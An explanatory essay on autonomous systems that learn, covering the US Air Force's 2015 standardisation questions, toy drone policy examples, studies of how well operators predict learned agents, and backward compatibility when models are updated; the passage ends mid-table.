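# Understanding and standardising autonomous systems that learn

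## How autonomous systems learn, and the problem the US Air Force described in 2015

An autonomous system is a machine that chooses among courses of action to reach a goal without step-by-step human instruction. Examples include self-driving cars, drones that find their own way around obstacles, and some warehouse robots and software agents. Engineers once wrote the rules for such machines by hand, but increasingly they let the machines learn from recorded examples or from practice, because nobody can list in advance everything a vehicle might meet. Operators cannot look up what a machine trained this way will do, and two machines of the same make may behave differently. Hand-written rules mostly avoid these problems.

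*Autonomous Horizons* (2015), the first volume of a U.S. Air Force series on autonomy, is an early official description of the problem. It came from the Office of the Chief Scientist, then headed by Mica Endsley, a specialist in how people keep track of a situation while automation does part of the work. The new challenges the office listed for learning machines included operators' difficulty in understanding them and the need to manage standardisation among systems that "have learned different lessons".

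### Two drones and one obstacle

To illustrate that phrase, suppose an air force buys two drones of the same type with identical software. Drone A flies over open coast for six months while Drone B flies under forest canopy, and each keeps adjusting its software based on its own flights. Both drones then encounter the same mast.

Each drone's next action depends on its policy, the learned rule that turns what a system observes into what it does. Suppose the policy is simple. Let *x* be the clear air above an obstacle, in tens of metres. The drone climbs over the obstacle if *w·x* − 1 is greater than zero, and otherwise flies around the side. The weight *w* is a number that learning can change. Both drones leave the factory with *w* = 0.6, so both climb when there is more than about 17 metres of clear air.

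On the coast, climbing nearly always works, so A's weight gradually rises to 0.7. Under the trees, climbing often means hitting a branch, so B's weight falls to 0.4. The mast has 20 metres of clear air above it, so *x* = 2. A's sum is 0.7 × 2 − 1 = 0.4, so it climbs. B's sum is 0.4 × 2 − 1 = −0.2, so it goes around.

Each drone has learned a lesson, meaning a lasting change in behaviour caused by its data or experience, and each lesson makes sense in the place where the drone learned it. With 30 metres of clear air both drones climb, and with 10 metres both go around. They behave differently only between about 14 and 25 metres, so an inspector who never tested that range would pass them as identical. A pilot who has flown with A for months and then takes over B will expect the wrong manoeuvre at the mast.

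### What training does

A real policy differs from this toy mainly in size. Many learned policies are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple arithmetic units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds them up and passes on a result. A network may have millions of weights. According to the U.S. Air Force, the knowledge in such a network lies in the weights of the connections, which the program learns from a large set of example cases.

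*Autonomous Horizons*, the second volume of the series (Zacharias, Rogers and colleagues, 2019), describes how a designer builds such a system. The designer first picks a kind of model, such as a neural network that detects certain events, and then chooses the number of layers, the number of units in each, and the procedure that will set the weights. The system then goes into use, where it may or may not keep learning.

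The usual procedure is gradient descent. Training starts with a measure of error, *L*, which is large when the network's outputs are far from the wanted ones. For each weight the computer works out whether a slight increase would raise or lower the error, and by how much. It then moves the weight a small step in the helpful direction:

*w*(new) = *w*(old) − η · ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here ∂*L*/∂*w* is the slope of the error with respect to that weight, and η sets the size of the step. The backpropagation algorithm finds the slopes for all the weights in one backward pass through the network. The computer repeats the step many thousands of times. Where there are no right answers to copy, the system can instead practise through reinforcement learning, often in a simulator. It tries actions and receives a numerical reward, and the weights shift so that well-rewarded actions become more likely.

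Nobody writes the rule "climb if there are more than 17 metres of clear air". If the finished network behaves as though it followed such a rule, its makers discover this by observing it. A reader can work out the threshold by hand in the toy example, but nobody can do so for a network with millions of interacting weights.

A training run is one complete process of this kind, and parts of it are random. Engineers usually give the weights small random starting values, because units that started out the same would all receive the same corrections and never learn to do different jobs. The order of the examples is usually random too, as are many of the actions a system tries while practising. The computer draws these random numbers from a generator that starts from a chosen number, called the seed. The word is also used for the random starting point of a run. With the same seed, data and code,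 a run should in principle produce the same result, though small differences in how hardware rounds numbers can prevent this. A new seed leads to different weights, even when nothing else has changed.

### Frozen and adaptive systems

After release, the learned parts of a frozen system change only through an approved update. An adaptive system keeps learning in service. The *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) by the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, describes both options. A deployed machine might keep learning within established bounds, or its users might restrict it to the behaviours it acquired in training.

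A frozen system still responds to its surroundings. If the air force had frozen both drones at delivery, they would still climb over some obstacles and fly around others, but they would use the same threshold every month to choose between the two. Testers like this because the drones fly with the same policy that was tested. Drones A and B are adaptive, so a test describes their behaviour only on the day of the test.

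Learning is separate from autonomy, although the two often occur together. The U.S. Air Force used "automation" for systems that run with little or no human involvement but perform only the specific tasks their designers built them for. It treated autonomy as a matter of degree, based on how far a system can pursue its goals without outside help under uncertainty, for long periods and despite failures. The Defense Science Board distinguished automation from autonomy more sharply, calling a system automated if it follows prescriptive rules without deviation and autonomous only if it can put together and select its own courses of action. Hand-written planning software that never learns could meet the Board's definition of autonomy, whereas a thermostat does not become autonomous by learning its owner's habits.

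Zacharias and colleagues set a much stricter test for autonomy. They looked for flexibility in the task a system takes on, in its relationship with the people around it, and in how it solves a problem. They classed an ordinary autopilot as automated because it holds the course, speed and altitude that a pilot has set. They also classed adaptive cruise control and the Roomba vacuum cleaner as automated. They did not count Google's self-driving car as autonomous either, though it showed some flexibility in its relationship with the driver. The Defense Science Board's test is more useful for the problem of different lessons, because a car that has learned when to brake can surprise its driver whether or not it meets the stricter test.

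### The questions of section 5.2

Section 5.2 of the 2015 document covers learning systems in about a page, starting with the case for them. Designers have found it very hard, in theory and in practice, to foresee every combination of conditions and specify a response to each. They can instead build a learning system with a structure that can organise itself and adapt, which may work in a wider range of situations. The U.S. Air Force then named three challenges.

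The first problem was understandability. The logic and behaviour of a learning system can be opaque to the airman, and often its developers do not fully understand how it will behave either. Techniques exist for extracting approximate rules from the "black box", but these rules may miss some of what the system can do. Elsewhere in the volume, the office described a trade-off between transparency and performance. Systems built on simple logical rules are likely to be slow and brittle but can explain their behaviour, while a deep-learning network might be fast and adaptive but offer little explanation of how it reached a conclusion. The office wanted designers to weigh this trade-off explicitly.

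The second challenge was validation, which means showing before use that a system does what it should. The office judged current techniques generally insufficient for learned systems in safety-critical operations. Traditional methods trace each requirement to the software that fulfils it, but autonomous software has more possible states than anyone can test, and the boundaries of safe behaviour are hard to find.

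The third challenge, standardisation, takes the form of a string of questions. Most are about systems that continue to learn in practice, and the last is about systems frozen after training:

- Will the lessons of one system reach the others, so that they all operate with some consistency?
- By what criteria will anyone make sure that each system learns appropriate lessons, and that those lessons hold in other environments?
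- Or will the systems behave so differently that airmen struggle to predict them, interact with them correctly and calibrate their trust?
- If engineers freeze the algorithms after training, will the systems turn out as brittle as older software, unable to adapt to a changing world?

Calibrated trust means relying on a system as much as its performance in the situation at hand warrants. Automation has long been criticised as brittle, meaning that it works well in the conditions its designers imagined and fails outside them. All the questions apply to the two drones. B's caution about climbing was never passed to A, and it would be wrong for the coast. A pilot who switches from one drone to the other mispredicts what the new one will do. If the air force had stopped both drones from learning after delivery, B would have kept flying into branches.

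An advisory office raised these questions, and its views did not necessarily reflect Air Force policy. The office cited no experiment or incident showing that differently taught systems had confused anyone. In 2015 it was looking ahead over the coming decades.

### The argument in four premises

Without its question marks, the passage amounts to an argument with four premises, each of which evidence could support or undermine.

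1. Operators cannot read off what a learned policy will do.
2. Systems that learn separately come to behave differently.
3. Where they differ, people mispredict them and partner systems miscoordinate.
4. Freezing restores sameness at the price of adaptability.

The owner of a fleet (a group of systems of the same kind, or meant to work together, under one operator or authority) must therefore choose between machines that adapt and machines that match one another, and either choice has disadvantages.

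The second and third premises go beyond the 2015 text. Endsley's office raised the standardisation problem only for systems that keep learning in the field. The second premise also covers systems that learned in separate training runs and then stopped, such as two frozen policies from rival suppliers, or from one supplier using different seeds. If those also differ, freezing is a weaker remedy than it looks. The office also worried about airmen mispredicting machines, but did not discuss in this passage machines mispredicting each other. The third premise covers both, because a drone flying in formation with another needs to anticipate it just as a pilot would.

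The premises depend on one another. If operators could inspect a policy and see what it would do, differences between drones would be only a nuisance, and much of the third premise would no longer hold. Much also depends on what "read off" requires. An operator does not need to follow the arithmetic to form a good mental model, the working picture of a system that people use to predict it. Pilots predict other pilots without seeing inside their brains. If systems that learned separately nearly always ended up with the same behaviour, a single mental model would serve for the whole fleet and there would be little to standardise.

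The fourth premise holds only if the drones have the same policy when they are frozen. Freezing A and B today would permanently fix one at 0.7 and the other at 0.4. To make them alike again, the owner has to choose one policy, install it on every drone and then freeze it, which means deciding which drones' lessons to discard. How much the owner gives up by freezing depends on how fast the world changes compared with how often the owner can approve an update. An owner who can test and install a new policy every week gives up much less than one who needs three years.

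### How later defence studies took it up

A year after Endsley's office published its questions, the Defense Science Board raised similar ones, mostly while discussing testing. It asked how anyone can evaluate systems that change themselves every time they are used, and warned that their first verification will become outdated as they learn. Their behaviour depends on the sequence of stimuli they receive, so two copies with different histories may respond differently. The board also cautioned that a machine may surprise its operator in the middle of an operation if it has changed through learning and the operator's expectations have not. It proposed giving human teammates a training history of the machine, comparable to a soldier's service record and rank, or having people and machines rehearse missions together.

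The board was more optimistic about variety than the Air Force office was. It expected operators to spend time shaping their own "ever-evolving instantiation" of a system, which would end up better suited to their mission and style. That is attractive if the same crew keeps the same machine, but less so if crews rotate or a replacement drone arrives from another unit, a case the board did not work through. It did note that moving data from one copy of a program to another can give each a broader base to learn from.

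In August 2017 the Naval Research Advisory Committee, which advises the US Navy, observed that training data changes the software itself, and it called deep-learning components effectively "black boxes". It concluded that established verification, which matches known inputs with known responses, will not work for systems whose behaviour adapts to their experiences. It recommended a dedicated research programme on verifying learning systems. It did not consider what happens when two units have had different experiences.

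The second volume of *Autonomous Horizons* returned to that question in 2019, mainly to how systems pass lessons on. Zacharias and colleagues compared the ways machines gain knowledge with those found in nature. A designer can build knowledge in, a machine can gather it from experience, or machines can pass it to one another, which they called cultural learning. Their example of cultural learning was Tesla's "fleet learning", in which the company's network shares what one car learns about its surroundings with the others. They saw a serious obstacle for mixed groups of machines, because each system keeps its knowledge in its own model and parameters, in a form that other systems cannot use. For example, an identical drone could use a weight of 0.4 from Drone B, but a drone with a different network could not. They listed fleet learning across dissimilar systems as an unsolved research problem.

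## What it takes for an operator to understand a learned system

People can often predict what a machine will do without being able to describe how it works. Most lift passengers know what will happen when they press a button, but few could draw the control circuit. The first premise, that operators cannot tell what a learned policy will do by inspecting it, is therefore serious only if they have no other good way to predict its behaviour.

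Understandability is the degree to which an operator can form a mental model that correctly predicts the system's behaviour, including in new situations. If π(*x*) is what the policy does in situation *x*, and *m*(*x*) is what the operator expects it to do, then understandability is the share of situations in which *m*(*x*) = π(*x*). Some of those situations must be new, because an operator could predict ten familiar flights perfectly just by memorising them. Understandability also depends on the operator, so the engineer who trained a drone may understand it even if the pilot who flies it does not.

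Besides a mental model, which changes slowly, an operator needs a picture of the present moment. The U.S. Air Force, following Endsley's earlier work, called this situation awareness. It consists of perceiving what is there, comprehending what it means and projecting what will happen next. An operator with a poor mental model may perceive everything on the screen and still project wrongly.

### Understandability and four related properties

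*Human-AI Teaming* (National Academies, 2022) groups two kinds of help for operators under "transparency", which it defines as understandability and predictability. Display transparency is a real-time view of what the system is doing. Explainability provides the reasons for an action, usually after the system has taken it. It is clearer to keep these terms separate, because a system can offer a good display or a good explanation and still be hard to predict. Interpretability means that someone can read the system's internal mechanism and follow how inputs become actions. Reliability means only that the system usually succeeds.

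Imagine five versions of the drone that met the mast, each with just one of these properties:

- The transparent drone draws its planned path on the pilot's screen. The pilot sees that it is about to climb, but could not have said so a minute earlier and never learns why.
- The explainable drone has no such display. After landing it sends a note: it climbed because the wind was pushing it towards the trees. The note is true, and the pilot still does not know what the drone would do in a lighter wind.
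- The interpretable drone runs on a published decision tree with 5,000 branches. An engineer with a free afternoon can trace any choice it made. The pilot has two seconds.
- The reliable drone has never hit anything. Sometimes it goes over an obstacle and sometimes around, and nobody can tell which is coming.
- The understandable drone always turns left, even when there is a cliff on the left. It is a sealed box and it often crashes, but its pilot always knows what it is about to do.

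The pilot of the left-turning drone can take over before it reaches the cliff. The reliable drone is less of a worry on most days, but its pilot cannot safely fly a second aircraft close beside it.

### Why learned policies are hard to predict

A pilot can read the manual to learn how a conventional autopilot behaves, but a trained network comes with no list of rules from which to write a manual.

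Watching the drone is a slow way for an operator to learn how it behaves, because it has many inputs. Ten yes-or-no inputs give 1,024 possible situations, and twenty give more than a million. The operator would have only twenty effects to learn if each input acted separately, but in a network the inputs interact. For example, a crosswind might change the drone's choice only when the battery is low and the obstacle is narrow.

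Some inputs may also be ones that the operator never thinks about. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, call this representation mismatch: the person builds a mental model out of features that differ from the ones the machine uses. Take the toy drone as it left the factory, with a weight of 0.6 on *x*, the clear air in tens of metres. Suppose that its training flights in bright sun all happened to be over open country, and that it picked up a second input, *g*, which equals 1 when the sun dazzles the camera and 0 otherwise. It now climbs if

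0.6*x* + 0.5*g* − 1 > 0

At an obstacle with 15 metres of clear air, the sum on a dull day is 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, and the drone goes around. In glare the sum is 0.4, and the drone climbs. A pilot who has not thought of glare sees the drone respond to the same obstacle in two different ways and concludes that it is erratic, although nothing in the rule is random.

Operators also have trouble predicting where a learned system switches from one behaviour to another. A pilot who has seen the drone on dull days go around at 10 metres of clear air and climb at 30 has no reason to guess that the switch happens abruptly at about 17. With many inputs, the threshold becomes a surface, which may have a shape that nobody has mapped.

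### Rules extracted from a network

Engineers can try to write a manual for a learned policy after training it. They run the policy many times, record its observations and actions, and fit a simpler model to the record. This is often a decision tree, a series of questions such as "is there more than 17 metres of clear air?" that ends in an action. Then they check how often the tree's actions match the policy's. The idea is older than modern deep learning. When the U.S. Air Force mentioned such techniques in 2015, it cited a 1997 paper on neural networks that Endsley wrote with S. H. Huang.

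Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026), in *CausalXRL*, measured how often a decision tree and their own method predicted an agent's action in four simulated tasks. The tree was correct 94.1% of the time when the agent balanced a pole on a cart, a task described by four quantities, and 80.3% of the time in a small strategy game described by fourteen. Their own method, which estimates which quantities influence which others and predicts the action from those, reached 86.0% in the strategy game but was less accurate than the tree on the cart task. In a simulated search-and-rescue task with two agents, a medic and an engineer, *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) reports trees that matched the agents between 82.94% and 100% of the time, reaching 100% only for behaviour of a fixed kind.

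A bigger tree would usually agree with the policy more often, but a tree with thousands of branches is no easier to use than the interpretable drone. A high score can also hide the disagreements that matter. If emergencies make up 5% of a drone's decisions, a tree could be wrong in every one of them and still score 95%. The tree is also built from a record that contains only situations the policy happened to meet. Zhang and colleagues describe their models as faithful to the agent's behaviour over the runs they collected, and do not claim to have recovered the network's own computation. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) addresses part of this problem. It learns logical rules from agents and proposes measures of how well the rule for each action generalises. An engineer can use these measures to spot a narrow rule, but not to find out how the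 agent would act in situations outside the record.

### Surprises from rule-based automation

Opaque machines existed before learning ones. Airliner automation in the 1990s ran on rules that engineers had written and pilots had studied, but it still surprised pilots. Nadine Sarter and David Woods described this in a 1995 paper whose title begins "How in the world did I ever get into that mode". When a system works as designed but does something its operator did not expect, the event is usually called an automation surprise.

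Modes are a common cause of misunderstanding. Suppose a dial sets the angle of descent in one mode and the speed of descent in another. A pilot who enters "33" and expects a gentle 3.3 degrees may get 3,300 feet per minute. The pilot may know both of these simple rules but have lost track of which one applies, perhaps because the automation changed mode by itself.

This history suggests that learning is not the only source of surprises, since a system with a complete list of rules can still be hard to predict in the cockpit. But when a written rule surprises a crew, an investigator can find the rule, and the airline can teach it or ask the manufacturer to change the display. The U.S. Air Force recommended using consistent logic across a system's functions and designing displays that make differences between modes obvious. When a learned policy surprises a crew, an investigator may be able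 to reproduce the behaviour but still have no short rule to teach.

### Two experiments from 2019

Experiments can test whether people can learn to predict such a policy. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) recruited 124 students with no training in AI to watch an agent play a simple war game built for the study. At each of 14 decision points, the agent had to attack one of four areas of the map, and the students predicted its choice before seeing what it did.

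The researchers divided participants into four groups. The first saw only the game. The second also saw saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the input that most affect the agent's calculations. The third saw bars showing how many points of each type the agent expected from each possible action. The fourth saw both the maps and the bars.

When the students described at the end how the agent made decisions, those who had seen both kinds of explanation did significantly better than those who had seen neither. The bars also exposed a flaw in the agent. During training it had sometimes acted at random, which included attacking its own side, and it kept predicting penalties from such accidents after the random actions had stopped. Only eight students noticed this, and all of them had seen the bars.

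The predictions went less well, and no group improved over the 14 decisions. When the agent did something counter-intuitive, such as attacking an enemy elsewhere instead of saving a friendly base, every group scored at or below the 25% expected from guessing. At three decision points, the students with both explanations did worst and those with none did best. One student with no explanation correctly reasoned that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health, while some students with both explanations tried to weigh everything they had seen. The group with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined. People can evidently get better at describing a policy without getting better at predicting it. However, a pilot would have far longer to learn how a drone behaves than these students had over 14 decisions.

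Bansal and colleagues gave people more practice and an easier question. Their participants, online workers, did not have to predict what a machine would do, only when it would be wrong. The researchers call the division between a system's successes and its failures its error boundary. Objects moved along a simulated assembly line, and a system called Marvin judged whether each was defective. The worker could accept Marvin's answer, gaining 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 if it was wrong, or press a button to compute the answer for no gain or loss. If *p* is the chance that Marvin is right, accepting pays on average when

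4*p* − 16(1 − *p*) > 0

which means when *p* is above 0.8. Calibrated trust has an exact meaning in this game: accept when Marvin's chance of being right on the object in front of you is above 80%, and otherwise compute.

Each condition had 25 workers, and the results depended heavily on the shape of the error boundary. In one version Marvin failed on every small circle and on nothing else. One worker first learned to distrust small red circles, lost money on small blue ones, and finally worked out that colour was irrelevant. Workers did worse when the errors followed two separate patterns instead of one, and generally did worse when the objects had more visible features. When Marvin failed on most objects of a certain kind but never on others, workers still improved with practice. When it failed on 85% of objects of that kind and 15% of the rest, the share of correct choices stayed near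 half.

Two details qualify that last result. Workers had little reward for learning the pattern, since one who knew it perfectly would have gained only 1 cent on average from each object worth accepting (0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16). However, the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter of workers to remove careless ones, which probably makes those who remained look like better learners than average. Neither detail affects the main finding that systems with exactly the same accuracy produced different results for the team, depending on how easy their mistakes were to learn.

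### Explanations tested in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since invented many more ways to explain learned agents, but have mostly not tested whether they help. In *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Gyevnar and Towers (2025) criticise researchers for routinely leaving people out of their evaluations, or asking participants only how confident they feel. An earlier survey of 74 papers in the field found user studies in only 16.

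In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) ran a missing test of whether explanations help people identify an agent's goal. They trained four agents to play the video game Ms. Pacman, each with a different goal: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as fast as possible. One hundred people then saw explanations of an agent's decisions and had to say which goal it was pursuing. Random guesses would be right 25% of the time.

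| Explanation | Correct answers | Average rating of own understanding (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar moment during training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of the rewards the agent expects | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Sentence naming the agent's next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

People who saw the sentence were nearly as confident that they understood as people who saw the video, but they identified the goal correctly about half as often. Only 20.8% of the answers they marked "very confident" were correct. The forecast worked well mainly for the agent that was trying to lose, because only that agent had negative rewards and people could spot the minus sign. With the saliency map, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals. Towers and colleagues suggest that the map consistently leads people to the wrong goal because the features people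 consider important for a given goal differ from those that matter to the network. Identifying a goal is a different task from predicting the next move, but someone who has the goal wrong will struggle to predict moves in any new situation where the goals call for different ones.

Some recent results are more encouraging. Zhang and colleagues tested their causal graphs on eight experienced players of strategy games. Each player predicted what would happen next, sometimes using a graph and sometimes using the earlier game states and a score for each input's influence. They got 8 of 8 predictions right with the graphs and 4 of 8 without. If the graphs had made no difference and the answers were independent, there would have been about a 1 in 26 chance of all four mistakes occurring without the graphs. The result is suggestive, and the researchers call the study exploratory. One player needed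 help to see that two arrows running in opposite directions meant a trade-off. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) also found that people predicted a team of agents better with its explanations than with a baseline. The explanations showed how the agents' tasks depended on one another, which the baseline left out, and marked which events were certain and which were only possible.

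Another approach is to teach the policy as a school would teach a subject. Narayan (2025), in *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, gave people lessons on two simulated robots and then tested them in unseen settings. One robot was a taxi on a small grid that lost one point for each move and more for driving through mud. People can work out the mud penalty from demonstrations, each of which rules out some values. If the taxi drives two extra squares to avoid one patch of mud but crosses it when the detour would add four, the penalty must be between two and four points. The people who reasoned this way, from behaviour to rewards, predicted the robots' behaviour best. Narayan also showed some participants wrong demonstrations and asked them to correct the robot's moves. The results suggest that correcting errors and talking through their reasoning helped people remember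 the policy.

The taxi has only a few rewards to discover, unlike a network trained on camera images. Narayan notes that even in simple settings, earlier teaching methods seemed to reach a limit when the policy was subtle. Counterfactual explanations, which show a similar situation in which the agent would have acted differently, have the same gap between laboratory and field. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) reports that they have helped people understand agents in controlled studies, but researchers have so far applied them to learned agents only in grid worlds and Atari games.

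Studies of vehicles have mostly tested displays. In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) put 48 drivers in a simulator with a partly automated car that sometimes failed to notice a hazard and gave no warning. Each group's windscreen showed either nothing extra, boxes around the objects the car had detected, the car's planned path, or both boxes and path. Drivers could tell from the display that the car had missed a pedestrian only because the pedestrian had no box or was standing in the planned path. The boxes improved situation awareness most, and better awareness seemed to be how the displays improved drivers' takeovers. The planned path increased trust most, though higher trust is not obviously an improvement when the car is missing hazards.

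Displays have the better record overall. The National Academies committee cited a review of 15 studies that found significant support for showing operators what the automation is doing. In one experiment it described, operators who also saw a software assistant's reasoning used its advice correctly 11% more often and rejected bad advice 12% more often. Adding information about the assistant's uncertainty brought further gains of 2% and 14%, respectively. These gains matter for safety, but a display shows what the system is doing now, so it helps less when an operator is planning an hour ahead and has to decide whether to send that drone.

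Developers can also change the policy instead of the explanation. *Self-CTRL* (2026) tested this with language models, which can state rules about their own behaviour. Training a model to behave as its rules described raised a predictor's accuracy from 73.0% to 78.5%, even when the predictor could not see the rules. Training the model to give better rules left accuracy almost unchanged, at 73.2%. This fits what happened with Marvin, since people learn regular behaviour more easily than irregular behaviour, whether or not it is explained to them. How far the result applies to pilots and drones is unknown.

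### Trust that outruns understanding

The U.S. Air Force named two errors an operator can make: over-trust, which leads to complacency, and under-trust, which leads crews to leave a useful system switched off. An explanation can push an operator toward either error, and research on trust helps to show why.

The National Academies committee drew on a 2004 model by John Lee and Katrina See, in which trust forms in three ways. People trust what makes them feel safe, what resembles something they already trust (as when a system "talks like a pilot"), and conclusions whose reasoning they have followed. Only the third way depends on understanding the system, and it takes the most time. A fluent explanation can raise trust in the other two ways without improving the operator's predictions. The committee cited studies in which explanations with no meaningful new information increased people's reliance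 on automation. The overconfident players in the Ms. Pacman test seem to be another example.

For the same reason, a questionnaire about trust is weak evidence that a display or explanation works. A better test is to compare reliance with performance case by case, as the assembly-line game did, and count both the good advice that operators refused and the bad advice they accepted.

### The comparison with human teammates

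A sceptic may argue that this asks too much of machines, and that if a track record is enough for a person, it should be enough for a drone. Nobody can read a wingman's brain, and a wingman's account of a decision may be wrong. Air forces certify pilots by watching them fly and keeping records, without any theory of how their neurons produce a turn. The U.S. Air Force conceded that even people who sit together and look at the same displays can interpret a situation differently.

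But people rely on what they share to predict one another. Two pilots have the same kind of eyes, get tired in similar ways, and have usually learned the same procedures. If one asks the other "what will you do if the engine fails?", both understand the question the same way. A pilot can also imagine being in the other's seat. That habit misleads people when they try to predict a machine. The students in the war game predicted wrongly when the agent's choice differed from what seemed sensible to them. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), a study of language models, explicitly instructs participants to guess the machine's answer and not give their own opinion. The National Academies committee pointed out that people and AI systems have very different sensors and probably quite different mental models for interpreting what they sense.

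A track record gives an operator an average failure rate. If a drone completes 3,000 flights without a failure, a standard statistical rule puts its failure rate below about 3/3,000, or one in a thousand, with 95% confidence. That bound applies to the same policy flying the same mix of missions, and is little help in judging the risk of a flight unlike most of the 3,000.

A system's average accuracy doesn't tell an operator which of its answers are wrong. Suppose Marvin is right 90% of the time. A worker who knows only this should accept every answer, and will earn an average of 0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 16 = 2 cents per object. A worker who also knows which objects Marvin gets wrong will accept only the other 90% and earn an average of 3.6 cents per object. Both workers use the same machine, so the difference comes entirely from the second worker's mental model.

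The sceptic is right about some jobs. If a drone flies a fixed route in familiar conditions, and nobody needs to take over or fly beside it, its owner mostly needs to know how often it fails. The sceptic is also right that people can understand a system without seeing inside it. Marvin's workers received no explanation, and they learned its simpler failures from practice and feedback. The first premise is therefore true of the mechanism but too strong as a claim about operators. They can learn to predict a learned system when its behaviour is regular and follows cues they can see. The U.S. Air Force recommended that crews and machines train together, including in situations beyond what the system was designed for, so that crews would recognise the signs of a system near its limits. Such training loses its value if the system changes after the crew has learned it.

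## When an update makes the operator's knowledge wrong

A crew's knowledge of a system can go out of date when the maker replaces the policy, even with a better one. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, give the example of a doctor who uses software to predict which patients will soon be readmitted to hospital. The software is right 95% of the time, and over a year the doctor learns to trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is right 98% of the time but makes mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor does not know this and keeps trusting its predictions for them.

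Endsley (2019), in *Explainable and Transparent AI*, noted that developers may update learning systems daily, weekly or monthly, so training an operator once is not enough.

### Measuring backward compatibility

Backward compatibility is the share of cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right:

*C* = (cases both versions get right) / (cases the old version gets right)

Suppose the old version of a system gets 900 of 1,000 cases right and the new version gets 940 right, but the new one fails on 30 of the cases the old one got right.

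| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 870 | 30 | 900 |
| Old version wrong | 70 | 30 | 100 |
| Total | 940 | 60 | 1,000 |

The updated system still handles correctly 870 of the 900 cases the old version got right, a compatibility of 96.7%. It also corrects 70 of the old version's mistakes, for a net gain of 40 correct cases. That net figure doesn't show the 30 new mistakes, which occur where the operator had learned to rely on the system.

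The payments from the assembly-line game with Marvin, 4 cents for accepting a right answer and a loss of 16 for accepting a wrong one, give a rough idea of the damage. An operator who knows exactly which cases the old version gets wrong earns 3,600 cents. If that operator keeps accepting and rejecting the same cases after the update, the total falls to 870 × 4 − 30 × 16 = 3,000 cents. An operator who has learned nothing and accepts every answer earns more after the update, 2,800 cents instead of 2,000. So the update hurts the operator who had learned the old version's errors. That operator could now earn 3,760 cents, but only after learning the new pattern of errors.

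Bansal and colleagues also define compatibility for a single user, counting only the cases where that person trusted the old version. If a pilot always takes manual control near power lines, new mistakes there will not surprise that pilot. But a developer with thousands of users can rarely track what each one trusts, so the general score is more practical.

The compatibility score does not capture some changes that matter to an operator. Suppose an update makes a drone fly around masts that it used to climb over, and both manoeuvres are safe. Compatibility is 100%, but the pilot and anyone flying alongside now expect the wrong manoeuvre. For machines that move, measuring how often the action itself has changed would also be useful.

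### Marvin gets an update

Bansal and colleagues tested how updates affect people by changing Marvin halfway through a game of 150 objects, raising its accuracy from 80% to 85%. For one group of workers, the errors followed the same pattern as before. A second group got a compatible update. For example, if Marvin had been failing on blue squares, it now failed only on small blue squares. The third group got an incompatible update, which introduced errors on some objects that Marvin used to judge correctly.

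The compatible update raised the team's score. With the incompatible update, teams scored lower than they would have with no update, even though Marvin had become more accurate. Their scores dropped after the change, then levelled out as workers learned the new pattern. The loss was at least partly temporary, and a longer game would have allowed more time for Marvin's higher accuracy to offset it.

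The researchers then checked whether ordinary training produces compatible updates. They trained models to predict reoffending, loan defaults and deaths in hospital, first on 200 past cases and then on 5,000. The second model always performed better, but compatibility ranged from only 40% to 76%. In the worst case, a simple statistical model of hospital deaths, the new version failed on 60% of the cases the old one had got right. A model trained on 200 cases is very crude, so most product updates would probably change less.

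Their remedy was to change what training aims for. If *L* is the usual measure of error, the new version instead minimises

*L*(new) = *L* + λ · *D*

where *D* equals *L* on cases the old version got right and zero on all others. With λ = 2, an error on one of those cases counts three times as much as the same error elsewhere. In their tests, developers could gain some compatibility this way with little loss of accuracy, but pushing it further made the new version noticeably less accurate.

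*Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapts the penalty to each user and reports a better trade-off on average, though the benefit varied widely between users. But in a fleet, each user ends up with a different model, so anyone who borrows a colleague's machine has more to relearn.

### Negative flips

Researchers in image recognition met the same problem. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) calls a case a "negative flip" if the old version gets it right and the new version gets it wrong. The paper counts negative flips as a share of all cases, so the update in the worked example has a negative flip rate of 30/1,000, or 3%.

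Flips appear even when the design stays the same. Yan and colleagues trained one type of network twice on the same images. Both networks had an error rate of about 30%, but on 6.44% of all the images the first was right and the second was wrong. That figure would have been about 21% if their mistakes had been unrelated, so the networks shared many mistakes but far from all.

The researchers tried the penalty formula that Bansal and colleagues used. It reduced the flip rate only from 6.44% to 5.72% on the first collection of images, and raised it from 7.77% to 11.07% on a second. A method they called focal distillation worked much better. It trains the new network to reproduce the old network's outputs, with extra weight on images the old one got right. Flips on the first collection fell to 2.35%, while the error rate rose slightly, from 30.29% to 30.47%. Averaging the outputs of many networks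 reduced flips further, to 1.70%, but required 187 million weights instead of 12 million.

Later methods tried to lower these costs. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) reports that averaging the weights of several new networks into one reduces flips as much as averaging their outputs. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) deals with updates that add new categories, which are especially likely to cause flips. Protecting the old categories can leave the network worse at recognising the new ones. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) limits how many previously correct answers a system may lose as it learns to decline unanswerable questions.

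Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, measured flips between real releases of language models. Some of their results were:

| Update | Task | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Previously correct answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
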